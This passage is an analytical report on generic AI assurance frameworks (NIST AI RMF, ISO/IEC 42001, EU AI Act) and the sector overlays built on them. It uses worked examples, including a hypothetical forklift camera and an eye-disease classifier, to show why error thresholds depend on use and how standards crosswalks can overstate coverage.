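# Generic AI assurance frameworks and sector-specific overlays: what the overlays add, where they conflict, and whether general-purpose models can be assured generically

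## Generic AI assurance frameworks and sector guidance: the basic parts

AI assurance is the work of producing and checking evidence that justifies confidence in a stated claim about an AI system. Regulators do some of it before they allow a medical device onto the market, and a bank's auditors do some when they review a model that scores loan applicants. Since 2023, governments and standards bodies have published generic frameworks for assurance, which contain requirements or guidance intended for AI in any sector. (European texts usually call them "horizontal".) Healthcare, the car industry, finance and defence also have their own guidance, some of it much older. A sector overlay is a document that adds to, refines, limits or replaces parts of a generic framework for use in one sector. Much sector guidance does this without being called an overlay.

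Nobody can check a claim as broad as "this AI is trustworthy", so assurance needs narrower claims. The evidence required depends on whether a claim is about an organisation's processes, a model or a system in use. Records and interviews can settle a claim about processes, such as that the company investigates every reported failure within ten days. A claim about a model, meaning the trained program before anyone builds it into a product, might be that it answers 90% of a fixed set of questions correctly. Someone has to run the test to check that. A system in use includes the software around the model, the people who work with it and the place where they work. A claim about such a system might be that nurses who have a particular alarm catch more cases of sepsis than nurses who do not, and checking it requires evidence from a ward or a very similar setting.

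People usually want evidence about a system in use, which is the hardest kind to get. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, give the example of a program that predicts equipment failure. The prediction has little direct effect. The risk comes from how operators interpret it, how maintenance schedules change in response, and how a run of false alarms affects operators' trust. Most of the safety question therefore remains open even if the program scores very well in tests or comes from a well-run company.

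### The NIST framework

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency, released its framework in January 2023, following a direction from Congress in 2020. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) is voluntary and, in its own words, "non-sector-specific, and use-case agnostic". It has four functions:

- **Govern** covers the organisation: its policies, who answers for what, how staff learn to handle risk.
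- **Map** is the work of describing a system's purpose and setting and listing what could go wrong there.
- **Measure** covers testing for those risks and tracking them.
- **Manage** is deciding which risks to treat, treating them, and responding when something fails.

Govern applies to all of an organisation's risk management. An organisation can apply the other three functions to one system at one stage of its life, so the framework covers both processes and systems. But it has no pass mark. NIST lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate, and it does not certify anyone. When a company reports "following the NIST framework", its customers learn something about its method but very little about its results.

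Version 1.0 of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* was still current in August 2026, but NIST was revising it, partly because the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 instructed it to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. NIST has meanwhile been extending the framework through profiles, which adapt it to a sector, technology or use. The framework's overview page lists a generative AI profile from July 2024 and an April 2026 concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure.

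### ISO/IEC 42001

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It is a management system standard, which means it covers how an organisation runs its processes and does not certify that a given product is safe. The body of the standard sets requirements for the management system, and an annex lists 38 controls under nine objectives, according to the software vendor CyberSaint's guide *What is ISO 42001 Certification?* A control is a safeguard or practice that an organisation must have in place and can show evidence for. The organisation picks the controls that fit its situation and records the choice in a Statement of Applicability.

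Unlike the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 leads to a certificate. DQS, a company that issues these certificates, describes an independent two-stage audit. In management system audits generally, auditors first look mostly at documents and readiness, then check whether people work as the documents describe. If the organisation passes, it gets the certificate and the auditors return periodically. Since July 2025, a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, has set rules for certifiers. Its listed contents include the competence of audit staff, audit duration, and the grounds for suspending a certificate or narrowing its scope (ISO/IEC, 2025).

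The certificate means that an outside auditor examined the organisation's system for managing AI, within a stated scope, and found that it met the standard. It does not show that any model is accurate or that any product is safe, and it does not cover parts of the business outside the scope. It also does not give its holder a legal presumption of compliance with European law, which arises through a different mechanism.

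### The EU AI Act's high-risk requirements

The AI Act is a law whose central requirements apply to individual systems. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, distinguishes four levels of risk, from banned practices to systems that pose minimal or no risk. Most of the assurance work concerns high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a product that EU safety law already covers, or a safety component of one, such as the AI in a surgical robot. It can also be high-risk because of what people use it for, such as sorting job applications, scoring exams or deciding who gets a loan.

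Articles 9 to 15 set out what a high-risk system needs: risk management, data governance, technical documentation, logging, information for the people who deploy it, human oversight, and adequate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 9 includes a test of outcome as well as of procedure, since the risk that remains after all safeguards must be one that the provider can judge acceptable. Article 17 adds a duty on the provider as an organisation, which must run a quality management system. The provider then has to put the system through conformity assessment, the procedure that shows a product meets its legal requirements. Sometimes the provider carries this out internally, and sometimes an outside organisation called a notified body takes part. (ISO and IEC use the term more widely, so that in their vocabulary auditing a management system is conformity assessment too.)

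These articles describe results and processes. They do not give an engineer a test to run. Filling that gap is the job of harmonised standards, European standards whose use gives a legal presumption that the matching requirements are met. The route to that status is long:

1. The European Commission sends a request to the European standards bodies, in this case CEN and CENELEC.
2. A joint committee of experts drafts the standard, with an annex that maps its clauses to articles of the Act.
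3. The national standards bodies vote on it.
4. The Commission reviews the result against the law and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

The citation gives the standard its legal effect; until then, the standard is only good advice. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that citation shifts the burden of proof to public authorities, who would have to show that a provider following the standard does not comply. A provider can still ignore the standard and defend its own approach point by point. The text of the law, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 40*, grants the presumption of conformity only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements".

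The standards are late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, the Commission requested them in May 2023 and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, attributed the slow progress partly to the committees' difficulty in reaching consensus, even on which standards to write. The delay was one reason the EU postponed the high-risk rules in a 2026 amendment. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products already under EU safety law.

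One harmonised standard now exists. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the publication of EN 18286, a standard on quality management systems for AI providers in any sector. Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks regulation, dates its citation in the Official Journal to 14 October 2026. EN 18286 mainly supports Article 17, the duty that falls on the organisation, so the announcement's claim that the standard "changes everything" seems overstated. Standards for the requirements on the system itself, Articles 9 to 15, are still in development, and for now providers have to work out for themselves how to prove compliance. The Commission had not requested standards by October 2026 for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and go into many different products. It points their providers to a voluntary code of practice, which carries no presumption of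 conformity.

Europe wrote a new management standard even though ISO/IEC 42001 already existed. The Commission explains that the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 do not match the quality management system that the Act requires. ISO/IEC 42001 helps an organisation manage AI in pursuit of its own objectives, whereas the Act requires a system for keeping a regulated product within the law.

### A certified company with an unsafe product

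A product safety standard sets out how to show that a particular product's risk of harm is acceptable. A hypothetical example illustrates how it differs from a management system standard.

Suppose that a company, Pellworth Vision, sells a camera system that stops a forklift truck when someone walks into its path. Pellworth has properly earned an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Its board has signed an AI policy, every risk has a named owner, and staff log complaints and review them each month. Pellworth set its own criterion for the main hazard, which allows the system to miss one person in ten. In tests in a bright warehouse, the system missed one in twenty, so the engineers recorded a pass. The auditor follows several risks through the files and finds that the company does what its documents describe. A sharp auditor might well question the one-in-ten figure, but ISO/IEC 42001 sets no limit to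 compare it with.

Then a customer installs the system in a cold store. The workers wear pale hooded jackets, the lens fogs, and the system misses one person in five.

The certificate was accurate, but it covered Pellworth's processes, which were in order. A product safety standard for the same device would start with the stopping function. It would specify how often the function may fail, under what conditions of lighting, temperature and clothing, and who runs the test. Pellworth's system would have failed such a standard even in the bright warehouse, let alone in the cold store. Conversely, a two-person workshop with no real management system could build a detector that passes.

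The certificate is still useful to a buyer. A company that logs complaints and has to act on them should hear about the cold store and fix the fault sooner than a rival that does neither. Other things being equal, that is a reason to prefer Pellworth over the rival. But the certificate is evidence about how the company will behave after a failure, and its wording does little to prevent a buyer from mistaking it for evidence about the forklift.

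The AI Act combines both approaches, with Article 17 covering the organisation and Articles 9 to 15 covering the system. But it would not give Pellworth its missing number either, because Article 9 requires the remaining risk to be acceptable without specifying what level is acceptable. Engineers use the term "acceptance criterion" for the measured level at which a risk or error rate counts as tolerable. Bisconti and Galisai argue that generic standards are structurally unable to provide one, however they are drafted. Such standards can require a robustness test and define how to run it, but they cannot set one threshold that makes sense everywhere, because a rate of missed cases that is fine in content moderation would be unacceptable in a tool that supports medical diagnosis.

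### Why sectors had rules first

Sector regulators had spent decades setting acceptance criteria for products with no AI in them. Regulators of medical devices, vehicles and aircraft have authority over the product, whatever technique its maker used, so their existing rules already applied, if imperfectly, when makers began using machine learning. These regulators also had accident records, staff who knew the products, and often the power to keep a product off the market, which NIST does not have. US bank supervisors issued guidance on model risk in 2011, when "model" mostly meant a statistical formula. ISO 26262, the car industry's main standard for the safety of electronic systems, dates from the same year. The generic AI frameworks came more than a decade later.

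Generic frameworks filled a gap. No regulator examined software that sorts job applications before it was sold, as device regulators do for medical devices, and a vehicle safety regulator may know little about training data. One answer is to let each sector set its own rules while sharing expertise in AI. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, gave an early official version of this idea in its March 2024 report on AI accountability. It called for "sector-specific accountability with cross-sectoral horizontal capacity" and listed this among the points on which commenters largely agreed. In its fact sheet, NTIA suggested that the federal government could keep registries of high-risk AI deployments, incidents and audits, and provide evaluation and certification where needed. The report's recommendations bound no regulator, and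 its interest now is mainly historical, but its proposed division of labour is close to the one Bisconti and Galisai recommend for European standards, in which sectors share common methods and have their own thresholds.

Whether that division works depends on the answers to three questions. What do the sector overlays add to the generic frameworks besides new names for the same duties? Where do the two layers contradict or duplicate each other, and which one prevails? Can anyone assure a general-purpose model before knowing its use, if the acceptance criteria depend on that use?

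## How a sector overlay is built on a generic framework

The word "overlay" comes from computer security. NIST maintains a catalogue of security and privacy controls, SP 800-53, that ranges from login rights to power cabling. No system needs all of them, so a companion volume, SP 800-53B, sorts them into baselines, which are starting sets of controls. Three baselines are for systems where a security failure would do low, moderate or high damage, and a fourth is for privacy. US federal agencies must implement a minimum set of controls from the catalogue, and other organisations can use the baselines too.

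NIST wrote the baselines with a fairly ordinary office system in mind, with many users, a network connection and an organisation that has the staff to run the controls. A power plant's control system or a battlefield radio does not fit that picture. An overlay adjusts a baseline once for a whole group of such systems, so that each owner does not have to work out the changes alone. In NIST's definition, it may be "a fully specified set of controls, control enhancements, and other supporting information" that its authors derive by tailoring a baseline. (An enhancement is an extra requirement attached to a control.)

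Although NIST's definition calls an overlay "fully specified," NIST also accepts overlays that list only the controls relevant to one problem and leave the rest to the baseline, and overlays that do not start from a baseline. According to NIST's glossary entry for *overlay*, an overlay can be more or less stringent than the baseline. A buyer therefore cannot assume that a product that follows a sector overlay has met stricter rules than the baseline.

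### Tailoring one control

NIST is drafting a series of overlays for the security of AI systems. In January 2026, it published an annotated outline of the first, which covers predictive AI and contains eleven sample controls (NIST, 2026). One of them, RA-05 (vulnerability monitoring and scanning), requires an organisation to check its systems regularly for weaknesses. RA-05 is a useful example of tailoring because NIST changed it more than any of the others.

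NIST assumes that the organisation has rated its AI system as moderate-impact and already implements the moderate baseline, which includes RA-05. The first step is to select which controls also belong in the overlay. NIST did this by matching controls to the attacks and countermeasures in its own taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. RA-05 matched two entries. Controls that match no AI-specific risk remain only in the baseline, so an organisation that implemented the overlay alone would lack much of its ordinary security.

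NIST removed nothing from the baseline in this outline, although its tailoring rules allow removal. An organisation can drop a control on wireless access, for example, if its system has no wireless connection. It cannot drop a control that a law requires, and it must record its reason for each removal and have a responsible official approve it. If a control is impractical but the risk remains, the organisation looks for a substitute, which NIST calls a compensating control. For example, if a vendor hosts the model and refuses to let customers scan it, a customer might rely on an independent tester's reports instead, provided it can explain why they give comparable protection and accepts the remaining risk.

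Additions make up a larger part of the outline, with six of the eleven sample controls coming from outside the moderate baseline. One of these, SA-11(02), applies the concern behind RA-05 to development by requiring the developer to model threats and analyse vulnerabilities while building the system. NIST lists nearly fifty more controls and enhancements that it may include.

An overlay can also refine a control, which means changing what the control requires. NIST's template has a place to change a control's wording, but none of the eleven samples uses it. For RA-05, a refinement might extend the required scan of "the system and hosted applications" to include the model's own files.

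Many controls contain blanks, and filling one in is called assigning a value. The original text of RA-05 appears in FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Monitoring and Scanning*, a page from the US government's programme for approving cloud services. It requires scans at an "organization-defined frequency", or at random, and whenever new vulnerabilities come to light. In the overlay, NIST replaces the open frequency with scans at deployment, after significant changes to the model or its data pipeline, and at intervals that the organisation sets from a risk assessment. The first two make the control more specific. For example, a company that retrains its model could no longer wait for the scan at the end of the month. The third still lets the organisation choose the frequency. RA-05 is the only sample control for which NIST proposes a value. This is unfortunate, because a value becomes a permanent part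 of the control once an organisation adopts it, and an auditor can check it.

All eleven controls come with guidance. For RA-05, NIST lists parts of an AI system that differ from ordinary office software, such as machine learning libraries that change often, and suggests that organisations consider how to adapt their scanning tools to them. An auditor would find it hard to fail an organisation on this guidance, because the organisation can follow it by considering the question without changing its tools.

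### Where the AI security overlays stand

The series appears to be behind schedule. NIST planned to release the first public drafts by the third quarter of fiscal year 2026 (April to June) and to finish the series in 2027 if resources allowed. The January outline was still the latest document on the project's web page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, after an update on 20 October 2026. That update renamed the project from Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) to COSIS because of an executive order that the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced on 29 September. The order replaces "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in federal agencies' language. NIST has not altered its older documents.

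The taxonomy of attacks is also changing. On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft of a new edition that focuses on attacks on AI agents and is open for comment until 18 December. Once that edition is final, NIST will presumably have to revisit how it matches attacks to controls. The overlays are voluntary, and NIST invites organisations to use as many or as few of the suggestions as they find useful.

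NIST divides these overlays by type of AI use rather than by sector: generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and the work of AI developers. The outline for predictive AI has two example uses, a business that predicts equipment failures and an employer that screens CVs, and the sample controls have the same guidance for both. That is reasonable for security, because an attacker would probably use much the same methods to steal either model. But the overlays concentrate on confidentiality, integrity and availability rather than on the consequences of errors that occur without an attack, which could be a stopped machine for the business and a lost job for the applicant.

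SP 800-53B suggests overlays for sectors including healthcare, finance and transportation, and an organisation can apply several overlays to one baseline. A hospital could in principle combine the predictive AI overlay with a healthcare one. NIST suggests that overlays include instructions for combining them and handling conflicts, and it warns that widely divergent overlays on the same topic could be counterproductive.

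### Three ways to build

Tailoring requires a list of controls to start from. The NIST AI Risk Management Framework has no such list, so a sector that wants to adapt it writes a profile. NIST's *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025), a preliminary draft, is a profile of a different framework, the Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, and arranges its guidance on AI under that framework's outcomes. An outcome might be that the organisation knows which AI systems it runs, and the organisation chooses its own controls to achieve it. This suits a sector whose members vary widely in size, but it makes two companies' compliance hard to compare.

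A third way is to explain, clause by clause, how to apply an existing standard without changing any of its requirements. ISO/TS 24971-2 does this for machine learning in medical devices, although it adds AI guidance to the sector's own risk standard rather than sector guidance to a generic AI framework.

The three types of overlay differ in whether a company that complies with the overlay also complies with the parent framework. A company that follows clause-by-clause guidance is still following the original standard, so it keeps any certificate or legal status that depends on that standard. However, such guidance cannot introduce a binding pass mark. A tailored list can, but it may also remove or weaken controls, so a company can comply with the overlay and fall short of the baseline. This problem hardly arises with a profile of a voluntary framework, because the framework had no pass mark.

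A tailored list also needs the most upkeep. When NIST revises a control in the catalogue, every overlay that quotes or modifies it may become out of date. NIST therefore asks authors to record which version of SP 800-53 they used and what events should trigger an update.

Real documents combine these methods. The Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework, for example, adds control objectives for financial firms to NIST's AI framework. The January outline for predictive AI is formatted as a tailored list, but apart from its six additions and the value for RA-05, its content is closer to clause-by-clause guidance.

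### Hooks for thresholds

The blank in RA-05 is a place in a generic document where someone else can supply a number. Bisconti and Galisai propose that European standards include such places by design, and call them hooks. Sectors would use the hooks to set error thresholds, such as the limit Pellworth lacked for its forklift camera.

In this model, the generic standard specifies families of tests, the processes a provider must follow and the form of the evidence. A sector or application profile refers to those tests and supplies the operating conditions and pass marks, but it is not supposed to invent its own basic method for testing AI. For example, a generic robustness standard might define how to test a system on data unlike its training data, and how to check whether its stated confidence matches how often it is right. A clinical profile for triage would use the same tests and require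 a minimum sensitivity (the share of real cases the system catches) and a minimum specificity (the share of healthy people it correctly clears), at stated rates of disease. A rail profile could use the same tests with different limits. Laboratories could then reuse their tools and skills across sectors.

This arrangement adds work because a provider has to assemble evidence from two layers, and the people who check it have to understand both. Bisconti and Galisai warn of gaps where the sector's authority and the digital authority each assume that the other is responsible for a control. They sensibly suggest cross-training and cooperation, but these do not settle which authority is responsible.

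Their case for separate thresholds rests on brief examples, and a calculation makes it more precise. Take a classifier that detects an eye disease with 98% sensitivity and 98% specificity. A health service uses it in two places, a screening programme where 1% of the people tested have the disease, and a specialist clinic where 20% do. Assume that both rates stay the same in the two places. (They may well not, because patients at a clinic tend to have more advanced disease.) The share of alarms that are right is

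(sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

where prevalence is the share of people tested who have the disease. For every 10,000 people, the results are:

| | Screening (1% have the disease) | Clinic (20% have the disease) |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 100 | 2,000 |
| Correct alarms | 98 | 1,960 |
| False alarms | 198 | 160 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 33% | 92% |
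| Missed cases | 2 | 40 |
| Share of all-clears that are wrong | 0.02% | 0.5% |

Two out of three alarms in the screening programme are false, even though the classifier is as good as it was in the clinic. Healthy people are so numerous in screening that the 2% it wrongly flags outnumber all the sick people. To make screening alarms as reliable as those in the clinic, the developer would have to cut the false alarms from 198 to 8 by raising the specificity to about 99.92%. However, a patient whom the classifier clears in the clinic is about 25 times as likely to have the disease as someone it clears in screening, so the clinic has more reason to demand a higher sensitivity.

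Whether 33% is good enough depends on what happens after an alarm. Two false alarms for each correct one may be tolerable if an alarm leads to a second, harmless eye test, but not if it leads straight to surgery. Roughly, acting on the screening alarms does more good than harm only if a correct alarm does at least twice as much good as a false one does harm. In the clinic, acting is worthwhile even if a false alarm does twelve times as much harm as a correct one does good. The same test result therefore needs a different acceptance criterion in each place.

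### Which thresholds could be generic

Some thresholds could still apply in every sector, and the best candidates concern the quality of the evidence. If a test contains 100 people with the disease and the classifier catches 98 of them, its true sensitivity could plausibly be as low as 93%. A generic standard could require the lower end of that range, not only the measured value, to meet the sector's limit. Bisconti and Galisai already propose reporting test results with confidence intervals and a measure of variation between runs, so this requirement would go only slightly further. The required confidence level would probably still have to rise with the stakes.

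A generic framework could also require a system to beat a program that never raises an alarm, on a measure that counts missed cases separately. This rule needs no knowledge of the sector. The eye classifier is right for 98% of people in both places, but in the screening programme, a program that never raises an alarm would be right for 99% and miss every case. Any standard based on overall accuracy would rank that useless program higher.

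NIST's security baselines are generic, but they become stricter as the potential damage rises. A generic AI standard could likewise set a few graded error limits, with the strictest for systems that can kill. Bisconti and Galisai show that a single threshold cannot serve everyone, but not that a few graded thresholds would also fail.

The eye classifier is a problem for the ladder because its two uses would sit on the same rung but need different error limits. Both uses involve the same disease and, let us suppose, the same harm when the classifier misses a case. To separate them, the standard would have to take into account how common the disease is among the people tested and what doctors do after an alarm, and it would then be describing a particular use. Purely sectoral thresholds have a similar problem, since both uses are in healthcare and could be in the same hospital. Bisconti and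 Galisai allow for profiles that cover an application instead of a whole sector, and those look like the better place to set error limits.

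## How standards crosswalks are made and what they can show

A company that must satisfy both a generic framework and its own sector's requirements will want to know how much of the work for one also counts toward the other. The usual tool for this is a crosswalk, a table that pairs the provisions of one document with those of another. Unlike an overlay, a crosswalk does not change anyone's duties. Its maker only asserts that two existing provisions are related, and how useful this is depends on what the maker means by "related", which makers of AI crosswalks often don't explain.

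### NIST's mapping method

NIST published a method for making crosswalks in 2024, *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines*. Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan (2024) wrote it for cybersecurity and privacy documents, though they expect it to work for other subjects. The mapper begins by writing down who will use the crosswalk and what they want to find out, which usually settles its direction. Direction matters because the share of a sector's requirements that a company meets by following the generic framework can be very different from the share of the generic framework it meets by following the sector's requirements. South Korea's Telecommunications Technology Association (TTA, 2024) compared its guidebook on trustworthy AI with NIST's AI framework from two perspectives instead of choosing one. One of them starts from the guidebook's 67 verification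 items and lists the relevant NIST outcomes for each.

Next, the mapper decides how finely to split both documents into provisions. NIST's AI framework divides its four functions into 19 categories and those into 72 subcategories, each describing one outcome. INCITS's *Crosswalk NIST AI RMF (1.0) and ISO/IEC 23894:2023* (2025), from a US standards committee, stays at the top level and maps the whole Govern function to ten headings in ISO/IEC 23894, an international guidance standard on AI risk. That row shows little more than that both documents discuss governance. Splitting finely gives better information but takes longer, and Scarfone and colleagues advise against mapping a thousand small items just because it is possible.

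The mapper then takes the provisions in pairs and labels each pair. NIST's scheme borrows five relations from set theory:

- **Equal**: the two provisions amount to the same thing.
- **Subset**: the second contains everything in the first and more.
- **Superset**: the first contains everything in the second and more.
- **Intersects with**: they overlap, but each has something that the other lacks.
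- **No relationship**: they do not overlap.

Each label also needs a rationale, because two provisions can be alike in wording, in meaning or in the results of carrying them out. Scarfone and colleagues give the example of two NIST frameworks that both require an organisation to manage identities and credentials, but one refers to "users" and the other to "individuals". The two provisions only intersect if they are compared by wording, but they are equal in meaning if "users" in one document means the same as "individuals" in the other.

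Scarfone and colleagues recommend that the mapper record a reason for every label and have other experts review a sample before doing the rest. NIST also accepts a much simpler product called a concept crosswalk, which lists pairs of provisions without labels. It is quick to make, but Scarfone and colleagues say that mappings without labels save readers only "a little time", since anyone who wants to know how two provisions relate still has to read both.

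### Rows from real crosswalks

NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* page lists about a dozen crosswalks for the AI framework, some by NIST and others by outside bodies. NIST checks that a submitted crosswalk describes the AI framework accurately, but it does not vouch for the other document. It also warns that a listing does not mean either document fully covers the other.

Microsoft supplied the crosswalk to ISO/IEC 42001, which NIST hosts. It predates the published standard and cites the final draft. Three of its rows appear below, with a last column that adds the label Microsoft left out, as far as the clause titles allow a judgement. (Clauses that start with B give guidance on the standard's controls.)

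| NIST outcome | Paired clauses of ISO/IEC 42001 | Likely relation |
|---|---|---|
| Govern 2.2: staff and partners receive training in AI risk management | 7.2 Competence | Intersects, closely |
| Measure 2.2: evaluations with human subjects meet the rules that protect them and represent the relevant population | B.6.2.4 AI system verification and validation | Intersects, loosely |
| Manage 2.4: people have the means and the responsibility to override or switch off a system that departs from its intended use | Four clauses, on intended use (B.9.4), information for users (B.8.2), technical documentation (B.6.2.7) and responsible design processes (B.6.1.3) | Intersects at most |

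The first row is among the closest matches in the crosswalk, but it is not exact. Clause 7.2 requires people to be competent through education, training or experience, so a company could meet it by hiring experienced staff and training nobody. In the third row, none of the four titles concerns stopping a system, so a company could document a system's intended use thoroughly and still have nobody with the authority to switch it off.

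Microsoft found at least one ISO/IEC 42001 clause for each of the NIST framework's 72 outcomes, so counting filled rows would give 100% coverage. That figure would be close to meaningless, and it could also be misleading when applied to a certificate holder. Each organisation chooses which controls apply to it, so a customer cannot tell from a row that points to guidance on a control whether a particular supplier adopted that control.

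The table also contains small errors. Clause B.2.2 has the title "AI policy" in one row and "Customers" in another. ISO charges for the standard, so many readers have only these titles to rely on.

The second example links the NIST framework to AI Verify, a testing framework from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). AI Verify combines technical tests of a model with checks on a company's processes. In the crosswalk that NIST (2023) published with IMDA, each row covers a whole category of the NIST framework. The row for Govern 4, a culture that considers and communicates AI risk, refers to three sections on transparency, six on safety, all nine on fairness and one check on accountability. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Explaining the Crosswalk Between Singapore’s AI Verify Testing Framework and The U.S*, a reference to a whole section means that every process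 in it is relevant to the outcome. Relevant processes may not be enough to achieve the outcome, since a company could carry out every fairness check and still have engineers who are afraid to report a problem.

The two agencies left out AI Verify's technical tests, the part that produces measurements, because the NIST framework has no testing toolkit to pair them with. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the tests can still help a company reach NIST outcomes, for instance by calculating the fairness metrics that NIST suggests. So an unlabelled crosswalk can also understate how much two frameworks overlap.

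IMDA later made a more detailed table for NIST's generative AI profile. *Crosswalk Between NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) pairs each of more than 200 suggested actions with at least one AI Verify check. But it pairs 19 actions with the same check, Accountability 9.10.1. A company that passes that check has presumably done something useful towards those actions, but a reader cannot tell which ones it has completed.

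This would matter little if people treated the tables as indexes. But the AI Verify Foundation announced that the 2023 crosswalk would "allow companies to use AI Verify to achieve the desired outcomes" of both frameworks, and presented it as a step towards lower costs for industry. The crosswalk could plausibly lower costs, but the table doesn't label which AI Verify checks are sufficient, so it doesn't support the claim that companies can achieve both sets of outcomes.

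### Coverage of 87.5% or 37.5%

An invented example shows how much the labels matter. Suppose a warehouse safety association writes eight requirements for forklift camera systems like Pellworth's. Pellworth already follows a generic framework and wants to know how many of the eight it has met. Under the mapper's strict test, a sector requirement is a subset of a generic one only if anyone who meets the generic requirement necessarily meets the sector one.

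| | Sector requirement | Nearest generic requirement | Relation of sector to generic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | List every AI system in use | List every AI system in use | Equal |
| 2 | Train drivers in the system's known limits | Train everyone who works with an AI system in its known limits | Subset |
| 3 | Log every failure to stop for a person | Log every malfunction | Subset |
| 4 | Test at −25 °C with a fogged lens and workers in pale clothing | Test in conditions similar to those of use | Intersects |
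| 5 | Miss no more than one person in 1,000 | Set and record an acceptable error rate | Intersects |
| 6 | Report any injury to the safety authority within 24 hours | Tell customers about serious incidents | Intersects |
| 7 | Have an outside laboratory repeat the stopping test every year | Review performance regularly | Intersects |
| 8 | Fit a stop button within the driver's reach | None | No relationship |

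Seven of the eight sector requirements have a counterpart in the generic framework, so the reported coverage is 7 ÷ 8 = 87.5%. But the generic framework fully contains only the first three, so full coverage is 3 ÷ 8 = 37.5%. The difference is the four requirements that intersect, which include the test conditions and the error limit that would have caught Pellworth's failure in the cold store. Both percentages give a list of systems the same weight as a limit on how many people the truck may fail to detect.

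The lower figure is not very stable either. A mapper who judged by topic instead of duty might call requirement 4 a subset, reasoning that testing at −25 °C is one kind of testing in conditions of use. Applying the same reasoning to requirements 5 and 7 as well would double full coverage to 75%. If the association split the stop button requirement into three (fit it, keep it within reach, test it weekly), reported coverage would drop to 7 ÷ 10, or 70%, even though the two documents would share just as much as before.

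Reversing the direction changes the result. If the generic framework has 40 requirements, the sector list overlaps with 7 of them (17.5%) and fully contains only one, the list of systems (2.5%). If a supplier reports only "88% overlap between the two frameworks", its customers cannot tell what it measured.

Pellworth should still make the crosswalk. Suppose each sector requirement takes ten days of work from scratch, and Pellworth's existing evidence removes all of that work where the generic requirement contains the sector one and half of it where they intersect. Three requirements then take no extra time, four take five days each, and the stop button takes ten, so the total falls from 80 days to 30. This would save more than 60% of the work even though only 37.5% of the requirements are fully covered, but Pellworth would still need to do the remaining 30 days of work.

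### Why chained crosswalks go wrong

With dozens of frameworks in circulation, one shortcut is to map each one to a central document, often NIST's, and let software infer how the frameworks match each other. If A matches B and B matches C, the software infers that A matches C.

That inference can fail badly. For example, a sector rule might require warehouses to keep video of every emergency stop for a year. One mapper could pair it with a generic requirement to have a policy for storing and deleting recordings. Another could pair the same generic requirement with a privacy rule that personal data must be deleted once it is no longer needed. Both pairings are sound, but chaining them matches a rule about keeping video with a rule about deleting it.

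The published tables also produce odd matches when joined. Microsoft pairs the competence clause of ISO/IEC 42001 with Govern 2.2, on training. NIST and IMDA pair the category that includes Govern 2.2 with several AI Verify checks, including Data Governance 8.1.1. Joining the two tables would therefore match a clause on staff competence with a check from the part of AI Verify that covers the source and quality of data. This is largely because the second table maps whole categories, so it doesn't separate training from the other topics in the same category.

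Labels would prevent some of these errors. If A is a subset of B and B is a subset of C, then A is a subset of C, and the same holds for longer chains if every link runs in the same direction. But if A intersects B and B intersects C, A and C may not overlap, because B may share one part with A and a different part with C. Even the subset inference can fail if one mapper compared wording and the next compared results. Scarfone and colleagues similarly warn that when mappings record how one provision supports another, A may support B in a different way than B supports C, and that users should go back to the purpose and assumptions behind each mapping.

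### How far international standards meet the AI Act

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has done some of the most careful comparisons, because Europe had to decide which international standards it could reuse for the AI Act. Nativi and De Nigris (2021), in *AI Watch*, surveyed standards from ISO/IEC and other bodies soon after the Commission proposed the law. For each legal requirement, they wrote a summary, listed keywords and calculated an index of how suitable each standard they studied closely was for meeting it.

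A later review, *AI Watch* (Soler Garrido, Tolan and colleagues, 2023), relied more openly on expert judgement. It covered eight documents from the IEEE, an engineering association that writes standards. Two experts assessed each document separately with the same questionnaire, then met to agree on a result. They gave each document a score of up to 1 for each relevant article of the proposed Act, roughly the breadth of its coverage multiplied by the depth. A standard that dealt with 80% of an article at half the necessary detail would score about 0.4, whereas a simple crosswalk would record a match. Different experts then compared the most relevant documents with ISO/IEC work.

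One of the eight was IEEE 7000, a standard for dealing with ethical concerns in system design. The reviewers thought it useful for the Act's risk management article, but found that it mainly covers the early stages of a product's life, whereas the Act requires risk management throughout. It also leaves the choice of ethical values largely to the company. A company could therefore follow the standard properly and still miss risks the Act is meant to address.

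This method is better than relying on a single mapper. But the experts agreed on the score through discussion, so it doesn't show how much they disagreed at first, and the crosswalks from Microsoft, NIST and IMDA include no measure of agreement. That is a real weakness, because three disputed labels were enough to double Pellworth's coverage. The choice of criteria also affects the results. Soler Garrido and colleagues report that they found more gaps than the 2021 survey partly because their stricter rules excluded drafts that might not be ready in time and documents without binding requirements.

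For ISO/IEC standards specifically, Soler Garrido, Fano Yela and colleagues (2023), in *Analysis of the preliminary AI standardisation work plan*, concluded that the international standards then under consideration partially covered the Act's requirements, and that planned European standards would address many of the remaining gaps. The Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from 2024, shows how uneven the coverage was:

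| Area | What ISO/IEC work offered in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Risk management | A very different approach to what counts as a risk |
| Data governance | Various gaps, including measures tied to the risks of the particular system |
| Transparency | A possible foundation in a forthcoming taxonomy, if it covered risks to individuals and society |
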